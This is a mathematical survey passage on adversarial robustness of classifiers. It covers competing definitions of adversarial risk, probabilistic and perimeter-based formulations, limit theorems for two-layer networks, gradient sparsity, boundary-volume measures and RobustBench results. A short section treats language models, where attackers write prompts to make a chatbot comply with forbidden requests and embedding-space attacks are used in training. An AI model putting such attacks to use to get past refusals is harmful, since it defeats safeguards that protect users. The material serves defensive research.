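Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, the true label is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left, and the attack radius is 0.1. A perfect classifier has its threshold at zero. An adversary can move the input −0.06 to 0.03, where this classifier outputs 1. The usual adversarial risk counts this as an error because the original label was 0. But the true label at 0.03 is 1, so the classifier correctly labels the input it received.

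If the threshold shifts to 0.05, every point within reach of −0.06 gets label 0, so the usual risk counts the input as safe. But the classifier now assigns label 0 at 0.03, which is wrong. If success means that the classifier is wrong at the new point, the input is safe with the first threshold and vulnerable with the second, the opposite of the results under the usual risk.

Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, call the usual definition corrupted-instance risk and the alternative error-region risk. Corrupted-instance risk dilates the decision set and its complement. Error-region risk, like the isoperimetric bounds, dilates the error set, where the classifier disagrees with the truth. Prediction-change risk depends only on whether the classifier's answer changes, regardless of the truth. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses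 a stricter condition, under which a perturbation is adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged.

| An attack succeeds if | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.05 | Always answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the new answer differs from the original true label | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| the new answer is wrong at the new point | 0% | 12.5% | 55% |
| the new answer is wrong and the true label has not changed | 0% | 7.5% | 50% |
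| the new answer differs from the old answer | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The usual risk is the same for the perfect threshold and the shifted one. A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk at any radius, so under that definition accuracy and robustness cannot conflict, and a long boundary does not add to this risk.

However, computing error-region risk requires the true label at every point an adversary can reach, including points where there is no data. Where the class densities overlap, a point has no single true label. The usual risk needs only the labels of the data, so it is much easier to compute.

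Pydi and Jog also compare formal versions of the usual definition, in which the adversary chooses one destination for each input, chooses destinations at random, or shifts a whole class distribution without moving any mass farther than $\varepsilon$. They give conditions under which these versions agree, so choosing among them matters much less than deciding what counts as a successful attack.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a linear problem in which the label is a number proportional to $\theta\cdot x$ for a fixed vector $\theta$. A perturbation preserves this label if and only if it is perpendicular to $\theta$, so the label-preserving perturbations form a flat slice through the centre of the ball. For a linear predictor with weight vector $w$, the worst such perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the part of $w$ perpendicular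 to $\theta$. If a predictor depends only on $\theta\cdot x$, these perturbations don't change its output, although an attack that is also allowed to change the label could.

### True labels that change inside the ball

If the true label changes within the attack radius, a classifier with low adversarial risk must mislabel some points within that radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such cases with handwritten digits from MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit towards it within the permitted radius. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

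At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, a common test radius for MNIST, 21% of the automated alterations changed the label people gave the image. At 0.4, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones did. On the automated examples within 0.3 that changed the human label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never agreed with them.

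This happened even with a defence that was proven to preserve the network's correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now read as a different digit.

The transport bound for MNIST, which was zero at almost every radius below 0.5, cannot detect this problem. It depends only on conflicts between images in the sample, and MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits.

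Tramèr and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified example. One feature, equal to 1/2 or −1/2, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but almost always matches it in a tidied dataset. On that dataset, a classifier that uses only the second feature keeps nearly perfect accuracy under attacks of radius 0.99, even though such attacks can reverse the sign of the first feature and so change the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made real networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

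The problem also occurs with photographs, but to a lesser extent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found in a small study that people label only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because roughly 10% no longer fit their original label. Its scaling laws, which extrapolate from existing models, also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. If the same 10% applies to attacks on the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, such images may account for up to about 10 percentage points of its 24.7% error under attack.

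### Radii that vary from input to input

Giving each input its own radius does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true class. If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains an input whose true class differs from that of $x$, and a model that gives the whole ball one label gets some of it wrong. With a smaller radius, the ball still leaves out some changes that preserve the true class, such as a slight shift of the whole picture, which can be large in pixel distance.

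No choice of radius solves this problem if the distance is a poor measure of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance we could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* measures the threat of a perturbation by its direction and location as well as its size.

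Much of the geometric theory still holds when the radius $\varepsilon(x)$ varies with the input. A class-0 input is vulnerable if its distance to $A$ is less than $\varepsilon(x)$, and subtracting the standard risk still leaves two strips, though their width now varies. The proof of submodularity still works because the argument applies to one input at a time. In the transport bound, two inputs of opposite classes conflict if the distance between them is less than the sum of their radii. In the example on a line, setting $\varepsilon(x)$ to the smaller of 0.1 and the distance to the true boundary gives the same risks as the label-preserving definition in the table.

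But setting a variable radius requires knowing where the true label changes, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. A fixed radius avoids this circularity, but it has to be small enough that the ball doesn't cross a true boundary even for the inputs closest to one.

### An adversary confined to the data

The ball also contains points that never occur as natural inputs. Bungert and colleagues show the effect of these points in the earlier example with half of the data at −1 and half at +1. If the adversary may move inputs only to places where data occur, the risk equals the standard risk at any radius below 2. Above radius 2, the adversary can move each data point onto the other, and the lowest possible risk rises to 1/2. An unrestricted adversary can raise it to 1/2 at any radius above 1 by moving inputs into the empty space between the points.

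The restriction therefore matters most when gaps separate the classes. It makes no essential difference if both densities are positive everywhere. Nor does the restriction guarantee safety, since the attacks on the concentric spheres stayed on the data and still found errors. For security, the unrestricted model is usually more realistic, because an attacker who submits a digital image doesn't have to make it look like a natural photograph in every detail.

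### Counting most perturbations instead of all

The usual risk treats an input as lost even if only one point in its ball gets the wrong label. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that this is too conservative, because a few rare perturbations then determine the whole classifier. They draw perturbations at random, usually evenly from the ball, and count an input as lost only if more than a share $p$ of them get the wrong label. Let $m_x(A)$ be the probability that a random perturbation of $x$ lands in $A$. Their risk is

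$$\rho_0(\{x:m_x(A)>p\})+\rho_1(\{x:m_x(A^c)>p\}).$$

In high dimension, this condition is much weaker than it sounds. With a flat boundary and Euclidean perturbations, a correctly classified input is lost only if more than a share $p$ of its ball's volume lies beyond the boundary. For $p = 0.01$, this happens on a line when the input is within $0.98\varepsilon$ of the boundary, but in 3,072 dimensions only when it is within about $0.04\varepsilon$, because almost all of the ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre.

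For two bell curves whose means are 2 apart, in 3,072 dimensions with radius 0.5 and $p = 0.01$, the best flat boundary has a probabilistic risk of 16.4%. Its risk is 15.9% without an attack and 30.9% under a worst-case attack. Robey and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped classes of this kind, the excess of probabilistic risk over the lowest standard risk shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed $p$ between 0 and 1/2. The conflict between robustness and accuracy fades here because random perturbations hardly ever point towards the boundary. Robey and colleagues present the result as an escape from that conflict, but an adversary can choose the direction of the boundary.

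### The probabilistic perimeter

The original proposal also has a geometric flaw. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, point out that a misclassified input adds nothing to the probabilistic risk if most of its perturbations get the right label. Suppose again that the data sit at −1 and +1, with radius 0.5 and $p = 0.1$. Let the decision set contain everything to the right of zero and the short interval from −1.04 to −0.96. The classifier then mislabels the input at −1, and so mislabels half of all data. But only 8% of that input's perturbations land in the short interval, which is less than $p$, so the probabilistic risk is zero.

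The set $\{x:m_x(A)>p\}$ need not contain $A$, whereas a dilation always does. Bungert and colleagues repair this by starting from the standard risk and adding only correctly classified inputs that are too exposed:

$$R(A)+\rho_0(\{x\in A^c:m_x(A)>p\})+\rho_1(\{x\in A:m_x(A^c)>p\}).$$

The last two terms form a probabilistic perimeter. Equivalently, each input contributes the larger of its ordinary loss and its probabilistic loss to the risk. The example now has a risk of 1/2.

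This perimeter is still not submodular. If two separate islands labelled 1 each fill a share $0.6p$ of the ball around a class-0 input, neither island alone endangers the input, but their union does. Bungert and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold at $p$ with a function $\Psi$ of the wrongly labelled share:

$$\mathrm{Per}_{\Psi}(A)=\int_{A^c}\Psi(m_x(A))\,d\rho_0(x)+\int_A\Psi(m_x(A^c))\,d\rho_1(x).$$

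They prove submodularity whenever $\Psi$ is concave and non-decreasing. Their main choice is $\Psi_p(t)=\min(t/p,1)$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the threshold. This choice gives the average 0-1 loss over the worst share $p$ of perturbations, which is known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Robey and colleagues had already used this average in their training algorithm because it is easier to minimize than the threshold.

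For concave, non-decreasing $\Psi$, Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal decision set exists for both the original and the repaired risk. As in the worst-case problem, the proof minimizes over scores and then thresholds the minimizer, but it needs two extensions of the risk from sets to scores. The first, $S$, behaves well under limits, so it has a minimizer $u$. The second, $T$, is the average risk of a score's level sets. The paper shows that $T(u)\le S(u)$, and $S(u)$ is at most the risk of any set. The average risk of the level sets of $u$ is therefore no higher than the risk of any set, so almost all of these level sets are optimal.

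This argument fails for the sharp threshold, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the balls around two inputs of opposite classes overlap in a share $q$ of each ball, and let $p=0.9q$. A classifier that divides the overlap evenly between the labels loses neither input, because it mislabels only $q/2$ of each ball, which is less than $p$. It can do this with alternating stripes of any width, and as the stripes get finer, they converge to a score of 1/2 throughout the overlap. Thresholding this score gives the whole overlap to one class, so the other input is lost. Bungert and colleagues prove that solutions exist in the threshold model for scores, including those of neural networks with bounded weights, but not for decision sets.

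### What the parameter p interpolates between

For a fixed set with a smooth boundary, continuous densities and perturbations that favour no direction, the probabilistic perimeter divided by $\varepsilon$ tends to

$$\sigma\int_{\partial A}(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,dS$$

as the radius shrinks. Apart from the constant $\sigma$, this is the same weighted surface area as for worst-case attacks. The constant can be small. With the threshold and even perturbations from a Euclidean ball, $\sigma$ is 0.98 on a line but about 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions when $p=0.01$, and it is zero for $p\ge1/2$. Bungert and colleagues do not prove full Gamma-convergence, so the result does not show which Bayes classifier the minimizers approach.

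If perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of fixed radius, the lowest risk under $\Psi_p$ tends to the lowest adversarial risk as $p$ tends to zero. However, the sets that minimize the risk under $\Psi_p$ may not converge to adversarial minimizers. Suppose two class-0 inputs lie within reach of each other, and only the second has a ball that overlaps the ball of a class-1 input. If the second input is the least common of the three, the lowest adversarial risk is achieved by accepting an error on the second input. A probabilistic minimizer may label that single point 1, because random perturbations of the first input hit it with probability zero, but an adversary can move the first input exactly there. Convergence holds if random perturbations also land on nearby data points with positive probability.

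At the other extreme, the repaired risk approaches the standard risk as $p$ grows beyond 1, where $p$ is no longer a share but just a parameter. The original risk instead approaches zero for every classifier. The repaired model therefore interpolates between ordinary and adversarial training, as Robey and colleagues had claimed the original did.

### Random perturbations and real attacks

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

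| Training method | Accuracy on untouched images | Images with at least 99% of random changes labelled correctly | Accuracy under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, by projected gradient descent | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training greatly improves resistance to random noise with almost no loss of accuracy, but it provides no protection against an adversary who searches. The geometry of the $\ell_\infty$ ball may explain this. If a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values, 99% of random changes move an input towards it by less than about $1.3\varepsilon$, while the worst change moves it by $55\varepsilon$.

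The geometric repair made little difference when Bungert and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both versions had similar accuracy. The largest gap was on MNIST with $p=0.1$, where accuracy under attack was 14.2% for the repaired version and 8.9% for the original. The repair was meant to remove cases where an image is misclassified but most of its random perturbations get the right label. Some CIFAR-10 images had this flaw under both versions, and the experiments gave no strong evidence that the repair made them rarer.

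Bungert and colleagues attribute this to using a small sample in place of the exact average. Training drew 20 perturbations at a time, too few to isolate the worst 1%. Their theorem is also narrower than the experiment. It excludes optimal classifiers that mislabel an input while correctly labeling essentially all of its perturbations, but it allows those that correctly label 95% of them.

### One framework for many attacks

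Morris and Murray put the worst-case and probabilistic models into one framework. An attack function $\phi(x;A)$ equals 1 if the adversary can attack the input $x$ when the decision set is $A$, and 0 otherwise. The generalized risk is

$$R(A)+\rho_0(\{x\in A^c:\phi(x;A)=1\})+\rho_1(\{x\in A:\phi(x;A)=1\}).$$

Morris and Murray call the last two terms the adversarial deficit. For the usual attack, $\phi$ is 1 if the ball around $x$ contains both labels. For the repaired probabilistic model, $\phi$ is 1 if more than a share $p$ of perturbations receive a different label from $x$. Variable radii and attacks confined to the data also fit this form. The original probabilistic risk does not, because it can leave out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

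The definition alone does not guarantee that vulnerable inputs are near the decision boundary. Under error-region risk, for example, the classifier that always outputs 0 has no boundary, but class-0 inputs just left of zero are still vulnerable. Morris and Murray's convergence theorem therefore requires further conditions on $\phi$. The theorem applies to the threshold model if minimizers exist, but not to the version with a general $\Psi$.

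### Text and balls around embeddings

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest substitute for a ball is the set of texts that differ from the original in at most $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 20 tokens has about two million neighbours that differ in one token. The perimeter identity still applies because it holds for any distance, and the existence proof of Awasthi and colleagues covers a simple model of character replacement. But a ball of radius less than one token contains only the original text, so there is no small-radius limit, surface area or curvature.

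The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Many attacks on chatbots have no original text to stay close to, because the attacker may write any prompt that gets the model to comply with a forbidden request.

Some adversarial training restores a continuous ball by attacking embeddings, the vectors that a model converts its tokens into. The attack moves each vector by up to $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent can search for the worst change without trying different words. The decision set might then be the set of embedded prompts that the model refuses, and the theory applies to it as it does to images.

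Most points in an embedding ball correspond to no sequence of tokens, so an attacker who can only type cannot reach them. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance between the embeddings of any two tokens, replacing even one token moves its vector out of the ball, so the ball contains no text except the original. Robustness inside the ball may still carry over to real prompts, but the geometry doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested with attacks that use actual text.

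## What does the picture explain about trained neural networks?

Most of the theorems so far describe the decision set with the least adversarial risk among all measurable sets. A neural network can represent only some of these sets, its training stops after finitely many steps, and the attacks used in training find a harmful change but not always the worst one. The perimeter identity still applies to a trained network because it holds for every decision set. We need new proofs or measurements before we can draw conclusions about networks from the results about minimizers.

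### Small attacks as a gradient penalty

An older link between attacks and regularization uses the loss instead of the decision set. Fix a network and a true label, and let $L(x)$ be the loss at input $x$. A small change $\delta$ alters the loss by about $\nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$, and the dual norm gives the largest value of this product, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_*.$$

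Training against a small attack is therefore roughly ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input.

In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) made this penalty practical for large networks. Minimizing it exactly requires differentiating through a gradient, which is too slow at scale, so they estimated it from differences in the loss between nearby inputs. They trained robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and found the method competitive with adversarial training.

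The approximation fails if the gradient changes within the attack ball. Suppose the loss is flat up to a distance of 0.01 from an input and then rises with slope 100. The gradient at the input is zero, so the penalty is zero, but an attack of radius 0.03 raises the loss by 2. Finlay and Oberman's robustness bounds therefore require a limit on such sudden changes as well as a small gradient. The nonlocal total variation avoids this problem because it uses the highest and lowest scores in the whole ball.

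### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues proved a version of the selection theorem for actual networks. Their networks have one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and compute the score

$$f(x) = b_0+\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Training minimizes the average loss on $n$ samples, plus $\varepsilon$ times the nonlocal total variation on those samples, plus weight decay, a common penalty on large weights:

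$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big).$$

With the absolute-value loss, the first two terms together are the adversarial risk of the score. With other losses, the method is related to adversarial training, much as TRADES is.

The theorem lets the sample and the network grow while the attack radius and the weight decay shrink, at coupled rates:

$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\to0,\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt m}\to0,\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\to\alpha,\quad 0<\alpha<\infty.$$

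The first condition makes the sampling error small compared with the effect of the attack, and the second does the same for the error from using finitely many neurons. The third keeps the two penalties equally strong. One permitted choice is $m=n$ and $\varepsilon=\lambda=n^{-1/3}$.

With probability one, a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a score that minimizes

$$\int\|\nabla f\|_*\,(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

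among all scores with the least expected loss. The first term is the average size of the gradient. The second contains the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, which is the least weight decay that an infinitely wide network needs to represent $f$. The proof uses Gamma-convergence, as the selection theorem for sets does.

The dimension does not appear in these rates, whereas in the general theory the number of samples needed grows exponentially with it. The improvement comes from considering only functions that wide networks can represent efficiently. The conditions are still demanding, since for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ is about 0.16, five times the usual test radius of 8/255.

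The theorem also assumes that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm attains the least expected loss, which limits how much the penalties can select among optimal functions. Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score, so only one function can attain the least loss, and the penalties have no effect on the limit. With the absolute-value loss, an optimal score must be 1 where class 1 is denser and 0 where class 0 is denser. Functions with a finite Barron semi-norm are continuous, so they cannot jump from 0 to 1. The assumption therefore holds only if the two regions are separated by a layer of positive thickness where the classes are equally dense.

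### Why attacks in the maximum norm favour sparse gradients

A saliency map shows which pixels most affect a network's answer, often by plotting the gradient of the score at each pixel. Researchers had noticed that these maps look like noise for ordinary networks but are cleaner and sparser after adversarial training. Lunk and colleagues attribute this to the dual norm in the gradient penalty. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the dual norm is $\ell_1$, which statisticians often use to obtain sparse solutions.

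Suppose a linear score $w\cdot x$ must rise by 1 when the first pixel changes by 1 and the second by 0.8. The weights with the smallest Euclidean norm are about (0.61, 0.49), which use both pixels and have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.10. The weights (1, 0) also meet the requirement and have an $\ell_1$ norm of only 1, so the $\ell_1$ penalty favours using the first pixel alone. For a linear score, the Barron semi-norm equals the Euclidean norm of the weights, so the complexity term instead favours using both pixels.

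Lunk and colleagues first tested the idea on inputs spread evenly over a square with side 2. In an inner square with side 1, a coin toss decides the label. To the right of the inner square and directly below it, 90% of inputs have label 1, and elsewhere 10% do. An optimal boundary must therefore cross the inner square from its lower left corner to its upper right corner, but it can take any path between them. They used 1,000 samples, 2,000 neurons and a radius of 0.24. Ordinary training produced a highly irregular boundary inside the inner square. Adversarial training and the total-variation penalty both produced much simpler boundaries, which had sections parallel to the axes under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and were roughly diagonal under $\ell_2$ attacks.

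The perimeter explains the $\ell_2$ result better than the $\ell_\infty$ one. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the diagonal is the shortest path, with length 1.41. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the diagonal and every staircase that goes only right and up have the same weighted length, 2. The weighted perimeter therefore allows sections parallel to the axes but does not favour them, so something else must break the tie, such as the complexity term or the positive radius.

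They then increased the sample size $n$ from 100 to 10,000 while shrinking the radius in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. The accuracy of both ordinary and penalized networks approached 80%, the best possible for these data. The sum of the two limit penalties stayed orders of magnitude lower for the penalized networks than for the ordinary ones.

### How sparse are the gradients?

For images, Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways. One is the share of gradient entries below a threshold, which also rises if the whole gradient shrinks. The other, Hoyer sparsity, ignores overall size. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries, it is

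$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1},$$

which is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. The ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ in this formula is also the factor by which an $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts a flat boundary with normal direction $g$. Hoyer sparsity therefore measures how well the direction of the gradient resists these attacks.

The paper trained two-layer networks with 4,096 neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The table converts its results into shift factors and adds a gradient of pure random noise for comparison.

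| Gradient | Hoyer sparsity | Shift factor (between 1 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without weight decay | 0.12 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial training | 0.20 | 44.5 |
| Total-variation penalty | 0.22 | 43.5 |
| 3,072 independent normal numbers | 0.21 | 44.2 |

By this measure, the robust networks' gradients are about as sparse as random noise, and the ordinary networks' gradients are less sparse. The change in direction lowers the shift factor by only about 10%, so most of the gain in robustness must come from something else, such as boundaries that lie farther from the data.

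Larger networks showed the same trend. For ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, a larger training radius gave sparser gradients with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm. On CIFAR-10, even a small radius clearly changed the gradients while leaving accuracy about the same as after ordinary training. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

Two control experiments on CIFAR-10 support the dual-norm explanation, although the theorem does not cover the deep networks they used. Stronger weight decay hardly changed Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks changed the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradients but did not make them sparser, and larger $\ell_2$ radii slightly reduced Hoyer sparsity.

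### Measuring the boundary of a trained network

The perimeter comes from thickening a surface, so we can estimate the size of a network's boundary in the same way. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) does this by drawing random points from some region of the input space and attacking each one with a very small radius. The share of points whose label changes estimates the volume of a thin tube around the boundary. The volume of a thin enough tube is proportional to the boundary's surface area, by a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. Random sampling works in any dimension, whereas a grid with 100 points per side would need $100^d$ points in $d$ dimensions.

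Burfitt and colleagues sample from three regions: the whole input space, the surroundings of the training data, and the surroundings of points near the boundary between training classes. Their attack is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full radius in one step, in the direction that raises the loss. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the estimates tend to be too low. They found that far from the training data, the gradients of heavily trained networks were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made the attack much less effective there.

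One study compared networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Among convolutional networks, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate on new images. For fully connected networks, which don't use the arrangement of pixels, the relationship varied between datasets. These results concern accuracy on unaltered images, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness. The measured boundary volume also does not account for the class densities, which determine how much damage an adversary can do at each part of the boundary.

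### Learning with a guaranteed boundary volume

Learning theorists use "boundary volume" to mean the chance that an input lies within the attack radius $r$ of a point with a different label. Zhang and colleagues call this the boundary susceptibility probability. For a flat boundary through the centre of standard normal data, it is about $0.8r$ when $r$ is small.

A standard algorithm for competing with the best flat boundary fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign, which is accurate but may be very fragile. To come within $\tau$ of the best flat boundary's error, the algorithm uses polynomials of degree about $1/\tau^2$, or about 100 for $\tau=0.1$. One polynomial of that degree is the product of 100 coordinates, which changes sign wherever any of them crosses zero. Half of all inputs lie within 0.009 of its boundary, while only 0.7% lie that close to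 the flat boundary.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, repair this in three steps:

1. They fit the polynomial under extra constraints, which limit how often random noise changes its output and how many inputs are isolated, meaning that noise almost always changes their label.
2. They turn the polynomial into labels by cutting it at up to four different heights, each in its own slab of the input space.
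3. They correct the labels point by point. If noise around a point changes the label more than, say, 80% of the time, they switch that point's label.

The last step turns resistance to noise into resistance to an adversary. Let the noise have standard deviation $5r$ in each coordinate, and take an input $x$ whose label changes under at most 10% of the noise. Suppose a point $y$ within $r$ of $x$ has the other label. The noise distributions around $x$ and $y$ differ in at most 8% of their mass, so at least 82% of the noisy copies of $y$ have the label of $x$. The correction therefore switches the label of every such $y$ to match that of $x$.

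The final classifier's error is within order $\tau$ of the best flat boundary's error, and its boundary volume is of order $r+\tau$. This guarantee holds for normally distributed data and other log-concave distributions with thin enough tails.

The correction step works less well for other shapes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives the example of a band of width $r/100$ with label 1. Noise almost always moves points in the band out of it, so the correction erases the band, much as an opening does. For normally distributed data, the paper's new algorithm returns a classifier with boundary volume of order $Kr$ and an error within $\tau$ of the best among all classifiers whose boundary volume is at most $Kr$ at every radius $r$. $K$ is bounded for balls and at most of order $d^{1/4}$ for convex sets.

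The natural approach would be to fit a polynomial $P$ while keeping the average of $\max P-\min P$ over the attack balls small. This average is a form of the nonlocal total variation in which both classes count in both terms. But computing the maximum of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues instead look for a polynomial $Q(x,a)$ with one extra coordinate $a$, subject to

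$$\|\nabla_xQ\|_2\le\partial_aQ.$$

If we move from $(x+z,0)$ to $(x,r)$ with $\|z\|\le r$, the rise of $Q$ in the direction of $a$ outweighs any fall in the direction of $x$. So $Q(x,r)$ is at least as large as every value of $Q(\cdot,0)$ in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Likewise, $Q(x,-r)$ is no larger than any of those values. The difference $Q(x,r)-Q(x,-r)$ therefore bounds the range of the score over the ball without a search for the worst attack. The constraint on $Q$ is convex, so it can be included in an efficient optimization. In practice, it is enforced only on average, and the polynomial is then smoothed.

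These algorithms show that robustness need not make learning much slower in theory, but they are far too slow for images. At small radius, their running time is roughly $d^{K^2/\tau^2}$. For $d=3072$, $K=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this is about $10^{349}$, even without the logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Can we minimize the perimeter directly?

Bungert and Schmitt point out that adjusting a network against one attack per input, as adversarial training does, is mathematically sound only if the worst attack is unique. Suppose two points in a ball around a class-0 input share the highest score in that ball. Lowering the score at only one of them leaves the worst case unchanged, so training must lower both.

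Their duality formula handles such ties because its random walks can divide each input's mass among several points within reach. Let $\tilde\rho_0$ and $\tilde\rho_1$ be the class distributions after one step of such walks, with a separate walk for each class. For a continuous score $u$ between 0 and 1, the adversarial risk is then

$$\max_{\text{walks}}\;\Big\{\rho_1(\mathcal X)+\int u\,d(\tilde\rho_0-\tilde\rho_1)\Big\},$$

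where $\rho_1(\mathcal X)$ is the share of class 1. For fixed walks, the rate of change of this expression is easy to interpret: the learner should lower the score where more class-0 mass arrives and raise it where more class-1 mass arrives. Bungert and Schmitt prove that the walks attaining the maximum give all the subgradients of the total variation, which take the place of the gradient at kinks.

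In the earlier example, with half of the data at −1, half at +1 and a radius of 1.5, if both inputs step to 0, the two distributions coincide, the integral vanishes, and the risk is 1/2 for every score. This single pair of walks proves that no classifier can do better. In general, any pair of walks gives a lower bound on the minimum risk and any score gives an upper bound, so the gap between the two bounds limits how far either can be from the minimum.

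Bungert and Schmitt name as the natural next step a primal-dual algorithm, which would improve the score and the walks in turn, as in image denoising. It would have to overcome several obstacles:

- **Size.** A walk needs a probability for every point within reach. Even if each of 3,072 pixel values could only stay the same or move by $\varepsilon$ up or down, an image would have about $10^{1466}$ neighbours. A practical method would have to follow a few attacked copies of each image and could miss the worst one.
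- **Networks.** The problem is convex in the score but not in the weights of a network, so the convergence guarantees from imaging would not carry over.
- **Discontinuous scores.** Optimal classifiers jump at their boundary, and for merely bounded scores Bungert and Schmitt describe the subgradients only through a limiting process. In one of their examples, the best attack moves all the data to a single point, which no density can represent.

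### Robust accuracy today

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and also accepts stronger attacks designed for a particular model. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

Current sources disagree about which model leads on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists MeanSparse first, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. Croce and colleagues' table gives MeanSparse 73.10% and puts an adversarially trained network from the 2024 scaling-law study ahead of it, with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks that network first. A stronger attack on MeanSparse probably explains the difference, since RobustBench aims to report the best known robust accuracy for each model.

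The perimeter identity implies that the drop in accuracy from untouched to attacked images, divided by the radius, is the multiclass nonlocal perimeter. The values in the last column are lower bounds because the attacks may miss the worst change to an image.

| Model | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Untouched images | Attacked images | Nonlocal perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 30.2 |
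| CIFAR-10, TRADES (2019) | 8/255 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, current leader (2024) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse (2024) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 9.7 |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse (2024) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 10.6 |

The last two rows are Bunzel's AutoAttack figures, and stronger attacks may reduce them too. He notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the table may not include the best current defences.

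Between TRADES and the current leader, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 20.6 percentage points. Higher accuracy on unperturbed images contributed 8.8 points, and a smaller boundary term contributed 11.9. The geometry separates these two contributions but doesn't explain what caused them. The data distribution and the attack radius stayed the same, so the best possible decision set did too, and all the progress came from getting closer to it. The leading network has 94 layers, compared with 34 in the TRADES network, and several of the highest-ranked methods add artificially generated images to the training data. The theory allows every measurable set and assumes exact minimization, so it cannot predict how much the extra layers or generated images help.

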